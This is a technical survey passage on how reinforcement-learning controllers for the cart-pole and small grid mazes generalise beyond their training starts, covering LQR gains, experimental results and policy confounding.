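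The formula omits the drift that the pushes add. One push changes the cart's velocity by almost 0.2 m/s, so the controller cannot hold the cart at an arbitrary speed, and the real drift can differ from V by up to about 0.1 m/s. From the worst corner, a drift of 0.235 m/s would bring the cart to the end of the track at step 500. The estimate therefore cannot establish whether that start passes, but it does show that the great majority of standard starts are too mild to reveal that the policy ignores the cart.

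The drift is easier to see from starts outside the standard range. From a lean of 0.15 rad with everything else at zero, the cart drifts at V = 0.3675 m/s and leaves the track near step 327, with the pole upright. The older version of the task stops at 200 steps, so this run would still get a perfect score. If the cart starts 1.5 m from the centre and moves outwards at 0.3 m/s with the pole upright, it covers the remaining 0.9 m in 3 seconds and fails near step 150.

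By contrast, a cart that starts at rest 1.5 m from the middle stays roughly where it is, and the episode runs for the full 500 steps. A tester who changed only the cart's position could conclude that the policy handles displaced carts. A test can expose the missing response only if the cart starts with some speed, or gains some when the controller corrects a leaning pole, and the episode lasts long enough for the cart to reach the end of the track.

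Survival time is a poor measure of this weakness. Brownlee cites a review by Geva and Sitte that recommends also measuring how quickly a controller stabilises the system, how much it oscillates, and how far the cart strays from the centre. The last measure would show drift immediately. Some trained networks have ignored the cart in this way, and whether that counts as specification gaming depends on what the designer asked for.

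### Using all four variables

A controller that also responds to the cart can bring it back to the middle. Control engineers usually find the four weights, called gains, with the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). This method uses the linear equations of motion to calculate the feedback that minimises the total of the squared deviations from the target state and the squared force used.

An exercise in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, applies LQR to the cart-pole. When the controller has no time limit, the best feedback is a fixed weighted sum of the state variables, with the same weights for every starting state of the linear system. The starting state doesn't affect the weights because LQR calculates them from the equations of motion, not from the states visited in a practice run.

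The gains in *Comparison of Reinforcement Learning algorithms applied to the Cart Pole problem* (2018) give the force

u = 1.0000x + 1.7788x' + 26.3106θ + 3.8440θ'

in which u is in newtons and positive to the right. The paper designed them for its own example system, and it prints the state with the angle first. The numbers make sense with the cart's position first, as above. Taken in the printed order, they would make Gymnasium's cart-pole unstable.

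Applied to Gymnasium's constants in the corrected order, these gains make every small error die away. Substituting u for F in the two linear equations gives the characteristic equation

s⁴ + 3.89s³ + 21.75s² + 25.51s + 14.34 = 0

whose four solutions are the rates at which errors grow or shrink. All four have negative real parts, so every error shrinks. The slowest part of an error halves about once a second.

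Gymnasium allows only full-strength pushes, so controllers usually use the sign of the weighted sum to set the direction, as in Brownlee's linear rule. *Learning Programmatically Structured Representations with Perceptor Gradients* (2019) likewise converts an LQR controller's output into the environment's two actions. The gains above remain stable under this conversion if the pushes come often enough to act like an average force.

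The signs of the two cart terms are correct, even though they can make the controller push the cart away from the middle. If the cart is a metre to the right of the middle and the pole is upright, the sum is positive and the controller pushes the cart further right. This tips the pole to the left, so the controller then has to drive the cart left to stay underneath it, which brings the cart back towards the middle. A push straight towards the middle would tip the pole outwards, and the cart would have to follow it towards the end of the track.

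The position term effectively changes the controller's target angle for the pole. With these gains, each metre of displacement adds about 2.2 degrees of lean towards the middle. The velocity term increases that lean when the cart is moving outwards and reduces it when the cart is moving back.

The linear equations also show what each term contributes:

- With neither cart term, the cart keeps whatever speed it picked up. This is the rule that watches only the pole.
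- With the velocity term alone, the cart stops drifting but stays where it stops.
- With the position term alone, the cart swings back and forth past the middle, and the swings grow.
- With both terms, the cart comes to rest in the middle.

With these gains, the controller comfortably recovers from the starts where the other rules fail. If the cart starts 1.5 m from the centre, moving outwards at 0.3 m/s, it reaches about 1.7 m before turning back. If the pole starts with a lean of 0.15 rad, the cart moves about 0.35 m from the centre and returns. Both figures assume a force of adjustable size, which starts at about 2 N in the first case and 4 N in the second, well below the 10 N available. With full-strength pushes, the peak distances are slightly smaller.

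The exact weights matter less than their signs and approximate proportions. A short program from Colorado State University uses another set of weights, for a pole and cart of equal mass. With the signs of the angle terms reversed to match Gymnasium's convention, the weights are 2.6 for x, 5.4 for x', 53.6 for θ and 9.4 for θ'. They also stabilise Gymnasium's much lighter pole. Brownlee, again citing Geva and Sitte, reports that a simple random search easily finds working weights.

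*A General Control-Theoretic Approach for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that LQR can solve the cart-pole if the designer knows the masses, the pole's length and gravity, and it proposes learning ten unknown numbers in the equations when the designer does not. A designer needs those constants to calculate the best gains for a particular system, but given the tolerance described above, gains calculated for quite a different cart can also work.

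The rule does not require a complicated network either. In *Cellular Encoding Applied to Neurocontrol*, Whitley, Gruau and Pyeatt (1995) evolved both the structure and the weights of balancing networks. When they supplied the velocities as inputs, the search produced networks with no hidden units, which compute only a weighted sum of their inputs. They report that these linear solutions generalised well.

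Reinforcement learning can also find feedback on all four variables from a narrow range of starts. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, trained a network in simulation and ran it on a laboratory cart-pole without further training. Every training episode began with each of the four variables within 0.08 of zero. The network is piecewise affine, meaning it divides the possible states into regions and, in each one, computes the motor voltage as a weighted sum of the four variables plus a constant. On the real machine, it recovered when the researchers tapped the pole as far as about 14 degrees from upright.

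Their result does not show that a narrow range of starts is enough under Gymnasium's reward. Xu and Tran's network earned reward only while the cart was within 0.2 m of the middle and the pole within 0.2 rad of upright, and an episode could last 20 seconds. A policy that drifted from the middle at 0.1 m/s would stop earning reward after two seconds, but would get a perfect score in Gymnasium. Xu and Tran's reward therefore directly favoured policies that used the cart's position and velocity, whatever the starting states.

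Linear feedback on all four variables also fails when the cart is far enough from the centre, as Brownlee notes. One reason is that the rule begins the return by pushing the cart outward. From rest at 2.39 m, the first set of gains above would move the cart several centimetres further out before it turned back, so the episode would end when the cart reached 2.4 m. The rule is a good general solution for starts with some room to manoeuvre, but it doesn't recover from every recoverable state.

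The table gives the estimated step at which each rule fails in a 500-step test. "Full" means the rule reaches the time limit. Any variable not mentioned starts at zero. The two rules based on a single velocity use k = 0.25 s, and the rule with all four variables uses the first set of published gains.

| Starting state | Memorised sequence | Cart velocity in place of pole velocity | Pole only | All four variables |
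|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, exactly | Full | Between 200 and 500 (rough) | Full | Full |
| Cart at rest 1.5 m out | Full, if the practised path stays within 0.9 m | Between 200 and 500 (rough) | Full | Full; cart returns to the middle |
| All four variables at 0.05 | 24 | 43 | Full, narrowly; would leave the track near 571 | Full |
| Pole leaning 0.15 rad | 11 | 35 | 327 | Full; cart moves about 0.35 m |
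| Cart 1.5 m out, moving outwards at 0.3 m/s | 150 | 30 | 150 | Full; cart reaches about 1.7 m |

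## What experiments on pole balancing found

The four rules show how a policy can get a perfect score from c and still fail elsewhere, but not how often training produces such a policy. Experiments since 1990 give conflicting answers. Some found that networks trained from one start had learned only part of the task. Others found little or no harm from a single start, or good recovery after training from a narrow range of starts. Much of the conflict arises because the studies tested their policies on very different sets of starting states.

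### One start and no random pushes

Whitley and colleagues trained their networks with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. Each network had 35 weights, and the program kept a ranked population of up to 100 sets of weights. In each round it picked two sets, favouring those with higher ranks, and either combined them or made random changes to one. It then ran the new network on the cart-pole, with the number of steps until failure as the only feedback, and put the network into the ranking in place of the worst one.

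In the first experiments, the networks always began from the same starting state and chose their pushes without any randomness. They learned to balance the pole from that state, but Whitley and colleagues report that the networks had not learned a full solution for all states. The researchers give no scores for these networks and don't describe how the networks failed, so this is direct evidence of the problem but can't be used to estimate its size.

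The researchers then used the network's output as the probability of pushing right, so an output of 0.75 meant a 75% chance of a push to the right. This improved the controllers, but the researchers again published no figures. Whitley and colleagues attributed the improvement to random pushes taking a network through more of the state space.

For the rest of the study, each new network also started from a random state within the whole permitted range. The published scores therefore come from training that varied both the starts and the pushes, and none measures the effect of a single start.

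Whitley and colleagues saw a similar weakness in earlier programs that divided the states into boxes and searched for the right push in each box. If the pole starts and stays in favourable boxes, the pushes for all the other boxes can be wrong without affecting the score.

### The test on 625 starts

To measure how well the networks generalized, Whitley and colleagues tested them from 625 starts, which combined five values of each of the four state variables, from 5% to 95% of its range. They found similar results with 625 random starts and used the random starts for most of their comparisons. A network passed a start if it lasted 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds, which they considered long enough for it to recover or fail.

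The experiments compared the genetic algorithm with the adaptive heuristic critic, which replaces the two units of Barto, Sutton and Anderson's system with networks. The evaluating network, called the critic, learns to predict failure. Pushes become more likely if they lower the predicted risk of failure and less likely if they raise it.

The genetic algorithm found a successful network in all 50 of its runs. The critic method succeeded in 33 of 50, and the test included only those 33 networks.

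| Training method | Best network | Median | Worst network | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 446 of 625 | 315 | 24 | 89 |
| Adaptive critic | 372 of 625 | 196 | 70 | 79 |

Every network in the table had balanced the pole for 120,000 steps, or 40 minutes, from a random start. The worst one then passed fewer than 4% of the test starts. Balancing for a long time from one start was therefore poor evidence that a network could balance from others, even when it had trained with random starts and random pushes.

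### Starts that no policy can recover from

These scores make the networks look worse than they were. Even the best network failed from 179 starts, and Whitley and colleagues concluded that many of the starts were unrecoverable for any policy.

The linear equations from the worked example give a rough estimate of how many of the 625 starts were unrecoverable. Suppose the pole is leaning right by 10.8 degrees and turning further right at 0.9 rad/s. The best available push slows it at about 11.7 rad/s², so it travels another 2 degrees before it stops, which takes it past the 12-degree limit. If the test covered the same velocities as Anderson's program, the pole's angle and velocity alone would make about an eighth of random starts unrecoverable, or roughly 80 of the 625. Starts with the cart near the end of the track and moving outwards add to this number.

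On that estimate, no policy could have passed more than about 545 starts. The best network passed at least 80% of the recoverable starts, and the median genetic network at least 58%. This doesn't change the ranking of the two methods, because the unrecoverable starts lowered every network's score by the same amount. But raw scores such as 446 aren't comparable across studies that used different ranges of starts.

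A fairer score would count only the recoverable starts. Identifying them exactly requires a search over possible sequences of pushes. Counting every start that at least one of the tested controllers survives takes less computation, but it misses recoverable starts that none of them survives.

Unrecoverable starts also interfere with training. A good network that happens to be tested from one gets a low rank, and the genetic algorithm may discard it. Whitley and colleagues thought this did limited damage because a bad network still can't easily get a high rank.

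The critic method did much worse than the genetic algorithm when most starts were unrecoverable. In one version of the task, the researchers raised the failure limit from 12 to 74 degrees and drew starting angles from that wider range. In their tests the pole always fell once it leaned more than 45 degrees, so most starts were bound to fail. The genetic algorithm still learned, but the critic method succeeded in only one of 50 runs. Whitley and colleagues suggest that with so many failures, the critic comes to predict failure everywhere and so can't distinguish good pushes from bad ones. Widening the range of starts can therefore make learning harder if most of the added starts are unrecoverable.

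### A network that neglected the cart despite varied starts

Whitley and colleagues also removed or merged hidden units in their best networks until each had only one, which changed the score on the 625 starts by no more than 1%. In the reduced network from the critic method, the direct connections from the cart's position and velocity to the output had weights of zero. The one from the genetic algorithm used more information about the cart.

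The researchers then tested both networks from a difficult starting state, with the cart at the right-hand end of the track and moving left at high speed, and the pole leaning 36 degrees to the left. They raised the failure limit to 90 degrees so that the run could continue. The genetic network got the pole upright and then brought the cart under control. The critic's network also got the pole upright but didn't control the cart's speed, and the cart crashed into the left-hand end.

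This resembles the rule that depends only on the pole, but the match isn't exact. The remaining hidden unit may still have passed on some information about the cart. The hard start was also far outside the 12-degree range the network was trained on, so the crash doesn't show what the network would do with a fast cart and a nearly upright pole.

Even so, the result is hard to explain by the starting states alone. The critic's network had trained from random starts across the whole track, yet it still made little use of the cart's position and velocity, possibly because its reward depended only on avoiding failure. A policy could survive from many starts without ever bringing the cart back to the middle.

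The recorded runs also support part of the worked example. In networks from both methods, Whitley and colleagues noticed that the cart's velocity and the pole's angular velocity tended to move in opposite directions, as the equations predict.

### Fast learners and stricter tests

Some of the networks that learned fastest may simply have had easy starts. Whitley and colleagues found some evidence that these networks performed worse afterwards. They also cite the earlier paper *Is Learning Rate a Good Performance Criterion for Learning?* (Sammut and Cribb, 1990), in which programs that learned a task very quickly ended up with very specific strategies that did not transfer to other starting states. Sammut and Cribb conjectured a general trade-off between learning speed and generalisation.

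Larger populations also tended to learn more slowly and generalize better, though not consistently. With only five networks in the population, the genetic algorithm typically succeeded after 1,845 evaluations, and the median network passed 266 test starts. With 100 networks, it needed 3,579 evaluations, and the median rose to 315. But a population of 50 had a slightly lower average score than a population of five, despite learning more slowly.

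Because lucky starts might have been part of the problem, Whitley and colleagues made the stopping rule for training stricter. Instead of balancing for 120,000 steps once, a network had to do it two, three or four times in a row, each time from a new random start.

| Successes required in a row | Genetic algorithm: median passes | Genetic algorithm: standard deviation | Adaptive critic: median passes | Adaptive critic: standard deviation |
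|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 315 | 89 | 196 | 79 |
| 2 | 328 | 82 | 183 | 88 |
| 3 | 330 | 66 | 192 | 79 |
| 4 | 371 | 46 | 175 | 72 |

The first row of the original table for this experiment disagrees with the study's other tables, apparently because the mean and median labels are swapped. The medians given here follow the other tables.

For the genetic algorithm, the stricter rule raised the typical score and almost halved the spread. The best network did not improve (446 passes under the loosest rule and 428 under the strictest), so the main benefit was fewer poor networks. The typical number of evaluations rose from 3,579 to 5,507, so part of the gain may have come from longer training.

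The critic's networks did not improve. Whitley and colleagues suggest that training with the critic keeps the cart and pole in states that the critic rates highly, which may limit how much further training helps.

They also tried scoring each network on its average over three random starts, which more than doubled the training time and produced no improvement. They argued that random pushes already took each network through enough states to make extra starts redundant, but they did not test this by repeating the experiment without the pushes.

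### Deep networks trained with one seed

Twenty-five years later, Zhang and colleagues studied the same problem with much larger networks. They varied the number of training seeds. A policy trained with one seed began every episode in the same state, while one trained with 100 seeds had up to 100 different starting states. They then tested each policy on 100 other seeds and measured overfitting as the difference between its average training and test scores.

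Cart-pole policies that received the usual four state variables showed no overfitting with any number of seeds, but policies that received images of the cart and pole clearly overfit.

However, the test was narrow because the starts for the new seeds came from the environment's own small range. According to the estimates in the worked example, a policy that ignores the cart would get a full score from most of these starts. The experiment therefore could not have shown whether a policy trained with one seed had learned to bring the cart back.

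A small difference between training and test scores also doesn't mean that the policy is good. An appendix gives test scores for the cart-pole with four variables:

| Training seeds | Average test score (steps) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89.7 |
| 2 | 131.3 |
| 5 | 105.7 |
| 10 | 145.5 |
| 100 | 122.4 |

All of these scores are well below 200, the step limit in the older version of the task. The policy trained with one seed scored lowest, but the scores do not rise steadily with the number of seeds, and each average comes from only a few runs. The results are therefore weak evidence for or against the claim that training from a single starting state does harm. The policies were also far from reliable, whereas the failure at issue is a policy that scores perfectly in training but does poorly from other starting states.

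The image-based policies scored about 20 steps on the test, even with 100 seeds. An image contains thousands of pixel values, which give a network many more ways to recognise a particular training episode. But a policy that fails from nearly every new start hasn't learned the task, so these results don't show how a competent image-based policy would respond to new starts.

Other tasks gave clearer evidence that variety helps. In Acrobot, a policy must swing the tip of a two-link pendulum above a set height using only a motor at the joint between the links. Policies overfitted with few seeds but generalised well with about ten. In Reacher, where a two-link arm must reach a target, policies generalised well even with few seeds.

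The largest improvement came on Thrower, in which a simulated arm throws a ball into a box. Scores are negative, and higher is better. The average test score was about −101 with one training seed, −75 with two and −53 with five, but using 100 seeds raised it only to −50. Each seed also sets the position of the box, so a policy trained with one seed practises a single throw at a single target, and it does poorly on other seeds partly because it has not learned to aim.

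Thrower was also the only task on which Zhang and colleagues widened the starting states beyond the training range, multiplying the initial state by 5, 10, 20 or 100. Multipliers up to 20 changed the scores by only a few points. With a multiplier of 100, the score fell to −110 for the policy trained with one seed and to −59 for the one trained with 100 seeds. The number of training seeds therefore mattered much more than how far the test starts were outside the training range. In a harder version of the task, with five boxes and an input that identified the correct one, policies overfitted even with 100 seeds.

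### The randomised-reward test

Zhang and colleagues also tested directly whether networks memorise. In supervised learning, researchers can test this by giving the training examples random labels. A network that still learns the labels must have memorised them, because there is no pattern to find. Control tasks have no labels, so Zhang and colleagues randomised the reward instead.

In the cart-pole task, the researchers divided the pole's angle into three ranges. Each range had a set probability of getting a random reward multiplier between −1 and 1, and each seed had its own fixed multipliers. They trained the policies on this altered reward and tested them on the ordinary one.

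Policies trained with one seed learned the random rewards. With 100 seeds, no single set of multipliers applied to all of them, and the networks lacked the capacity to memorise every set. The policies trained with 100 seeds learned the ordinary task instead, but their performance collapsed once every range had a random multiplier. The same difference between one seed and 100 appeared on Thrower.

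In the cart-pole version, a policy could memorise the altered reward completely and still get a good test score, an important limitation that Zhang and colleagues mention in a footnote. The ordinary task rewards long episodes, so if the altered reward is positive in states where the pole can stay, the best policy for that reward also prolongs the episode and does well on the ordinary task.

There is a one-in-eight chance that all three random multipliers are negative. That is the only case in which every step is penalised, so the policy always does best by ending the episode quickly. A good score on this version therefore doesn't rule out memorisation. The test is more informative on Thrower, where a policy that follows the wrong reward is more likely to throw the ball to the wrong place.

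### Results from real cart-poles

A real machine adds small disturbances and never starts in exactly the same state twice. In *NFQ2.0*, Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) trained networks to swing up a hanging pole and balance it, using a cart-pole built from standard industrial parts. The first episode began near the middle of the track. Each later episode began where the previous one had ended, unless the cart had hit the end of the track, in which case it went back to the middle. The policy's behaviour therefore determined most of its starting states.

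All five runs of 500 episodes produced good policies within about 120 episodes, but performance later declined in two stages with different explanations.

Test scores got slightly worse in every run between about 120 and 200 episodes. Lange and colleagues attribute this to harder starts, so the policies had not necessarily got worse. After each training episode, the program updated the network while the pole swung freely, and the updates took longer as data accumulated. By about episode 200, the pole had lost almost all its energy before the test began, so the policy had to do more work to swing it up.

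After about 200 episodes, the policies deteriorated. Most of them dropped the pole, let it lean too far, or let the cart leave the middle of the track. More data and training did not fix this within 500 episodes. Lange and colleagues compare the decline to overfitting but leave the cause open. In a single run with a learning rate one-tenth as high, the decline was weaker or came later. This suggests that the training procedure was at least partly responsible, so the decline isn't good evidence that narrow starts cause harm.

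The later tests included a few sudden failures, most of which began with the cart close to the end of the track. The same policies performed about as well as those before and after them when tested from several random starts. Lange and colleagues concluded that the policies weren't fully reliable near the ends of the track. They suspected that the reward had led the policies away from those areas before they had been trained there enough. Successful learning can narrow the set of visited states in this way.

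The study also shows that a single test can be misleading. One policy, saved after 105 episodes, looked good in its original test, but in five longer tests from random starts, it dropped the pole several times after balancing it for a while.

One result seems to conflict with Whitley and colleagues' finding that random pushes helped. Lange and colleagues normally replaced some of the policy's actions with random ones during training. In one run without these random actions, the best policy held the pole within an average of 0.8 degrees of upright, better than any policy from the five standard runs. But their machine already supplied varied starts and disturbances, and the reward guided the policy towards the goal, while Whitley and colleagues' first networks were trained without any of these.

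Xu and Tran provide the best recent evidence that a narrow range of starts can be enough for balancing. In five recorded laboratory runs, their policy recovered from leans up to about three times as large as any in its training starts. During training, the policy sampled its motor voltage from a probability distribution, so it visited states well outside the starting range. Xu and Tran removed this randomness when they ran the policy on the machine.

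Their first policy for swinging the pole up worked in a deterministic simulation, but on the real machine it switched the motor voltage so violently that it broke a plastic wheel on the cart in under two seconds. Xu and Tran blame sensor noise, small errors in the model and a training program that didn't account for the motor's limits. Their explanation doesn't involve starting states, so a policy can fail outside training for reasons that no choice of starts would fix.

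Several other studies from 2025 and 2026 test policies under changed conditions without isolating the effect of the start on the cart-pole:

- *Q-Learning with Shift-Aware Upper Confidence Bound in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds random noise to the cart-pole's velocities partway through training.
- *Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes* (2025) changes the cart-pole's physical constants.
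- *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a change of starting state as a separate kind of shift, but tests it in a grid world, where the agent starts on the right side instead of the bottom.
- *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) controls a cart-pole from images and tests each method from ten starting states. Ten starts reveal little about rare failures, since a method that fails from a quarter of all starts would still pass all ten about 6% of the time.

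### Why the results disagree

The most important difference is the range of the tests. Whitley and colleagues (1993) tested starts across the whole track, with large angles and high speeds. Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested cart-pole starts only within a tiny fraction of that range. The same policy could pass the 2018 test and do badly on the 1993 one, so "no overfitting" and "not a full solution" don't contradict each other.

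The training methods also differed. The first networks in the 1993 study always started from the same state, received no random pushes and got only a single number as feedback. Zhang and colleagues' program learned the value of individual pushes from a memory of up to a million past steps, including many from early policies that soon dropped the pole. It therefore had information about leaning poles and bad pushes even though every episode began in the same state. Xu and Tran's policy was also trained with random actions, and its reward required the cart to stay near the middle.

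Zhang and colleagues saw overfitting when they trained networks on images but not when they trained them on state variables. This may be because a network given images has to extract the four state variables from them, and may instead learn other features that identify the training episodes.

Geva and Sitte (1993), in *Performance of temporal differences and reinforcement learning in the cart-pole experiment*, pointed out that most neural-network control methods had no standard measure of performance, and proposed criteria for the cart-pole. The later studies still use different criteria. Whitley and colleagues count successful starts, Zhang and colleagues subtract test scores from training scores, and Lange and colleagues measure how quickly and steadily the pole balances.

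None of these studies compares training from a single start with training from a wider range of starts while keeping everything else the same and testing over the whole recoverable range. Whitley and colleagues used a test that covered this range but published no scores for their single-start networks. Zhang and colleagues trained from a single start but did not test cart-pole from a wider range of starts. Xu and Tran did not train a policy from one fixed state for comparison.

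The missing experiment would train the same network with the same algorithm from c alone, from Gymnasium's standard range and from a wide range, each with and without random pushes. It would need enough runs to separate the effect of the starts from luck, and would include only policies that reach a perfect training score. The tests would vary the cart's position and speed separately from the pole's angle, because the equations predict that a policy learns much more from a single start about small leans than about a moving cart far from the middle.

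## How a policy's own habits create false correlations

A trained policy largely determines what it observes, because its earlier actions led to its present state. If it always reaches a place by the same route, facts about the route and facts about the place are correlated in the training data, even when nothing in the task connects them. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. Training from a single starting state doesn't determine how the policy behaves in states it never visits, and policy confounding is one way that behaviour can go wrong. It also explains how a policy can get worse at handling unusual situations while its training score stays perfect.

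### A maze where location reveals the signal

The main example is the Frozen T-Maze, a small grid that an agent (the program that carries out the policy) crosses from left to right. In the first cell, the agent receives a green or a purple signal. The far end has a green goal and a purple goal, and the agent receives a reward of +1 for reaching the one that matches the signal and −1 for reaching the other. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, which favours short routes. The agent observes its location at every step but the signal only in the first cell, so its network also receives a stack of recent observations as a memory.

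At first the agent has to remember the signal all the way across, because it may reach any cell after either signal. Later the policy settles on one route for each signal, along the top after green and along the bottom after purple. If the two routes don't overlap, the agent's location then shows which signal it received. A policy that heads for the green goal from every cell on the top route earns the full reward without using its memory.

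Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that learns only from episodes generated by its current policy. They then tested the agents with ice in the middle of the maze, which moved them from the upper route to the lower one or vice versa. The resulting paths were also possible in the original maze. An agent that remembered the signal could still have reached the right goal, but the trained agents could no longer choose correctly. Averaged over ten runs, their score on the icy maze first rose along with the training score, then fell as the agents settled on their routes.

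To check whether the agents had stopped using the signal, the researchers switched it from green to purple in the network's memory, left the other observations unchanged, and measured how much the action probabilities changed in each cell. At the start of training, the switch had almost no effect in any cell. After 10,000 steps it had a large effect in the top right cell, but that effect had weakened by 30,000 steps and disappeared by 100,000, while the effect in the first cell kept growing. The agents had therefore learned to use the signal late in the maze and then lost the ability. The low test score alone would have been weaker evidence, since the ice could have caused failures in other ways.

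### Representations that work only on visited states

A state representation, written Φ, keeps some of the variables that describe a state and drops the rest. In the Frozen T-Maze, the state s is the whole history of signals, locations and actions, and one possible Φ keeps only the current location.

A representation is Markov if it keeps everything needed to predict the reward and what comes next. For every state s, action a and possible next state s′, it must satisfy

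R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a)

Pr(Φ(s′) | s, a) = Pr(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a)

where R is the reward. The first condition means that the dropped variables don't affect the reward, and the second that they don't affect the variables kept at the next step. A Markov representation is minimal if it would stop being Markov without any one of its variables. The minimal representation of the Frozen T-Maze has two variables, the initial signal and the current location.

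A π-Markov representation has to meet the same two conditions only in the states that policy π visits, and only for the actions π might take there. Proposition 1 in *Bad Habits* compares the two kinds. Let F(Φ) be the set of variables that Φ keeps. For every policy π and every minimal Markov representation Φ*, there is a π-Markov representation Φπ such that, in every state π visits,

F(Φπ) ⊆ F(Φ*)

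and for some policies Φπ needs strictly fewer variables.

The first part holds because a representation that meets the conditions everywhere also meets them on the visited states. The second part holds because the visited states include fewer cases to tell apart. A general representation of the maze must distinguish a cell on the top route after a green signal from the same cell after a purple one. The trained policy never takes the top route after a purple signal, so after the first step the location is enough. A policy that never moves needs no variables, since its reward and next state are always the same.

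Proposition 1 shows that a smaller representation is possible, but not that a network will learn it. A large enough network could keep using the signal without losing reward. Suau and colleagues suggest that networks instead forget how to respond to the signal. Once almost all the training data come from the same few routes, the data no longer contain the cases from which the network learned that response.

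The smaller representation can also include variables that a general solution would ignore. In an example called Watch the Time, an agent crosses a grid from a fixed start to a fixed goal and observes both its location and the number of steps taken. If it always follows the same path, the step count determines its location, so a policy can choose every action from the step count alone. Such a policy works like the memorised sequence of pushes in the cart-pole example, with the step count determining which action comes next.

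### The policy as a common cause

When actions in the maze are random, the signal determines which goal gives a reward and the actions determine the location, so the signal and the location are unrelated. But a trained policy chooses its first move according to the signal, and that move affects every later location, so the signal and the location become correlated. The policy influences the observations at both one step and the next, which makes it a confounder, a common cause that can produce a correlation between two things that don't affect each other.

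The formal definition depends on the difference between observing a variable and setting it. Under the trained policy, an agent that arrives at the green goal always earns +1, because it goes there only after a green signal. If someone placed the agent at the green goal regardless of the signal, the reward could be +1 or −1. Writing do(…) for setting a variable from outside, and L for the location,

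R(L = green goal) = +1 under the policy

R(do(L = green goal)) = +1 or −1, depending on the signal

A policy confounds a representation if observing the representation's variables at certain values predicts a different reward or next step than setting them to those values. Suau and colleagues prove that this always happens when a π-Markov representation has fewer variables than a minimal Markov one. The ice in the test is a physical way of setting variables, since it changes the agent's route regardless of the signal.

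Policy confounding partly explains why the cart and pole velocities are nearly collinear in the cart-pole task. The physics sets their ratio, but the ratio persists only because the policy keeps the pole nearly upright.

### Other tests and partial remedies

Suau and colleagues built two more grid tasks. In Key2Door, the agent must collect a key near one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. It doesn't observe whether it has the key, so it must remember where it has been. Every training episode starts at the key's end, so the policy can treat any location near the door as proof that it has the key. The test starts the agent in the second-to-last cell without the key, so changing the starting state is enough to expose the shortcut in this task.

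In the Diversion task, the agent observes its row and column, and nothing is hidden. Its usual path stays in the top row, so the policy can ignore the row. In the test, a sign blocks the path and forces the agent into the bottom row. The task shows that policy confounding doesn't depend on memory.

In all three tasks, PPO improved on the test version at first and got worse after its policy settled. DQN, which learns the value of each action, performed optimally in both versions, even long after its policy had settled. It is an off-policy method, meaning it can learn from earlier policies' steps, which it stores in a memory called a replay buffer.

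DQN did well in the icy maze with a replay buffer of 100,000 steps, but its test performance declined when the buffer held only the latest 10,000. Its random exploration ended after 20,000 steps, so by step 30,000 the small buffer contained only data from the settled policy. The large buffer would have kept some exploratory steps until step 120,000. If this explains the decline, a large buffer delays the problem, which might still return in a long enough training run.

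Continuing to take random actions helped in some tasks. DQN with the small buffer generalised well in the icy maze if it kept choosing 10% of its actions at random. PPO stopped deteriorating there when random actions replaced its own 20% of the time. Noise also helped in Diversion, but it did not remove the false correlation in Key2Door.

These remedies have drawbacks. Random actions can be dangerous on a real machine, and too much noise changes which policy is best. Near a cliff edge, for example, an agent that sometimes steps in a random direction does better on a longer path away from the edge. Suau and colleagues do not offer a complete solution or establish how common the effect is outside simple tasks designed to show it.

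### Why the training weights matter

PPO's poor results may depend partly on a routine detail of its implementation. A policy-gradient method can weight each sampled action by its Q-value, the expected total reward after taking it, or by its advantage, which is the Q-value minus a baseline. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, studies a baseline equal to the average value of all the states that share a representation, and proves that the advantage is then

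A(s, a) = (1 − P) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

P is how often the policy is in exactly this state and takes this action, as a share of all the times it is in any state with the same representation. Q̃ is the average Q-value of the other state-action pairs whose states share that representation. A pair that accounts for nearly all of those times has P close to 1, so its advantage is close to zero.

Suau gives numbers for a version of Key2Door in which the agent can observe whether it has the key but represents only its location. At location 6, next to the door, moving right has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it under any policy.

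| Probability of choosing the best action | Chance of having the key at location 6 | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

With Q-values, every successful move through the door adds the same amount to the tendency to move right at location 6, however often the policy has already made that move. With advantages, these successful moves soon add almost nothing, while a rare attempt without the key has a large effect. The two weightings give the same gradient on average, but they differ in practice because training estimates the gradient from small batches, and all the samples of location 6 in a batch may come from cases where the policy has the key.

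Many PPO implementations rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread, which removes this effect. In tests on the same three tasks, PPO with unscaled advantages did well in both the training and test versions, while PPO with Q-values did badly in the test versions. Rescaling the advantages also made PPO fail the Key2Door test. The earlier difference between PPO and DQN therefore doesn't come only from the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. Larger batches improved the test results with Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the Frozen T-Maze.

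The table also suggests why noise didn't help in Key2Door. The agent has only two possible actions, so when 20% of its choices are replaced at random, it still takes the best action 90% of the time. At that rate it has the key on 99.9% of its visits to location 6, so the noise produces almost no examples of the agent being there without the key.

The same figure shows that advantages can give more weight to a rare case only if the case appears in the data. They probably work by preventing the habit from forming early in training, when visits without the key are still fairly common, and would help less if the policy already had the habit. Suau does not claim that training this way guarantees a policy will use the right variables, and draws no conclusions about more complex environments.

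Programs with a memory often train on short segments of long episodes, which can cause a related problem. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the missing earlier part of the episode can act as a confounder, creating false correlations between what happens in the segment and the rewards that follow. Storing the contents of the network's memory with each segment reduces the problem, but those contents aren't always available.

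### Replayed action sequences in Atari games

Researchers reported several effects of this kind before anyone described the general mechanism. The simplest involves Atari 2600 games, which run on a console with no source of random numbers. The original version of the Arcade Learning Environment, a widely used collection of these games for testing learning programs, started each game in the same state. The same actions always produced the same result, so a program could score well by memorising a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen.

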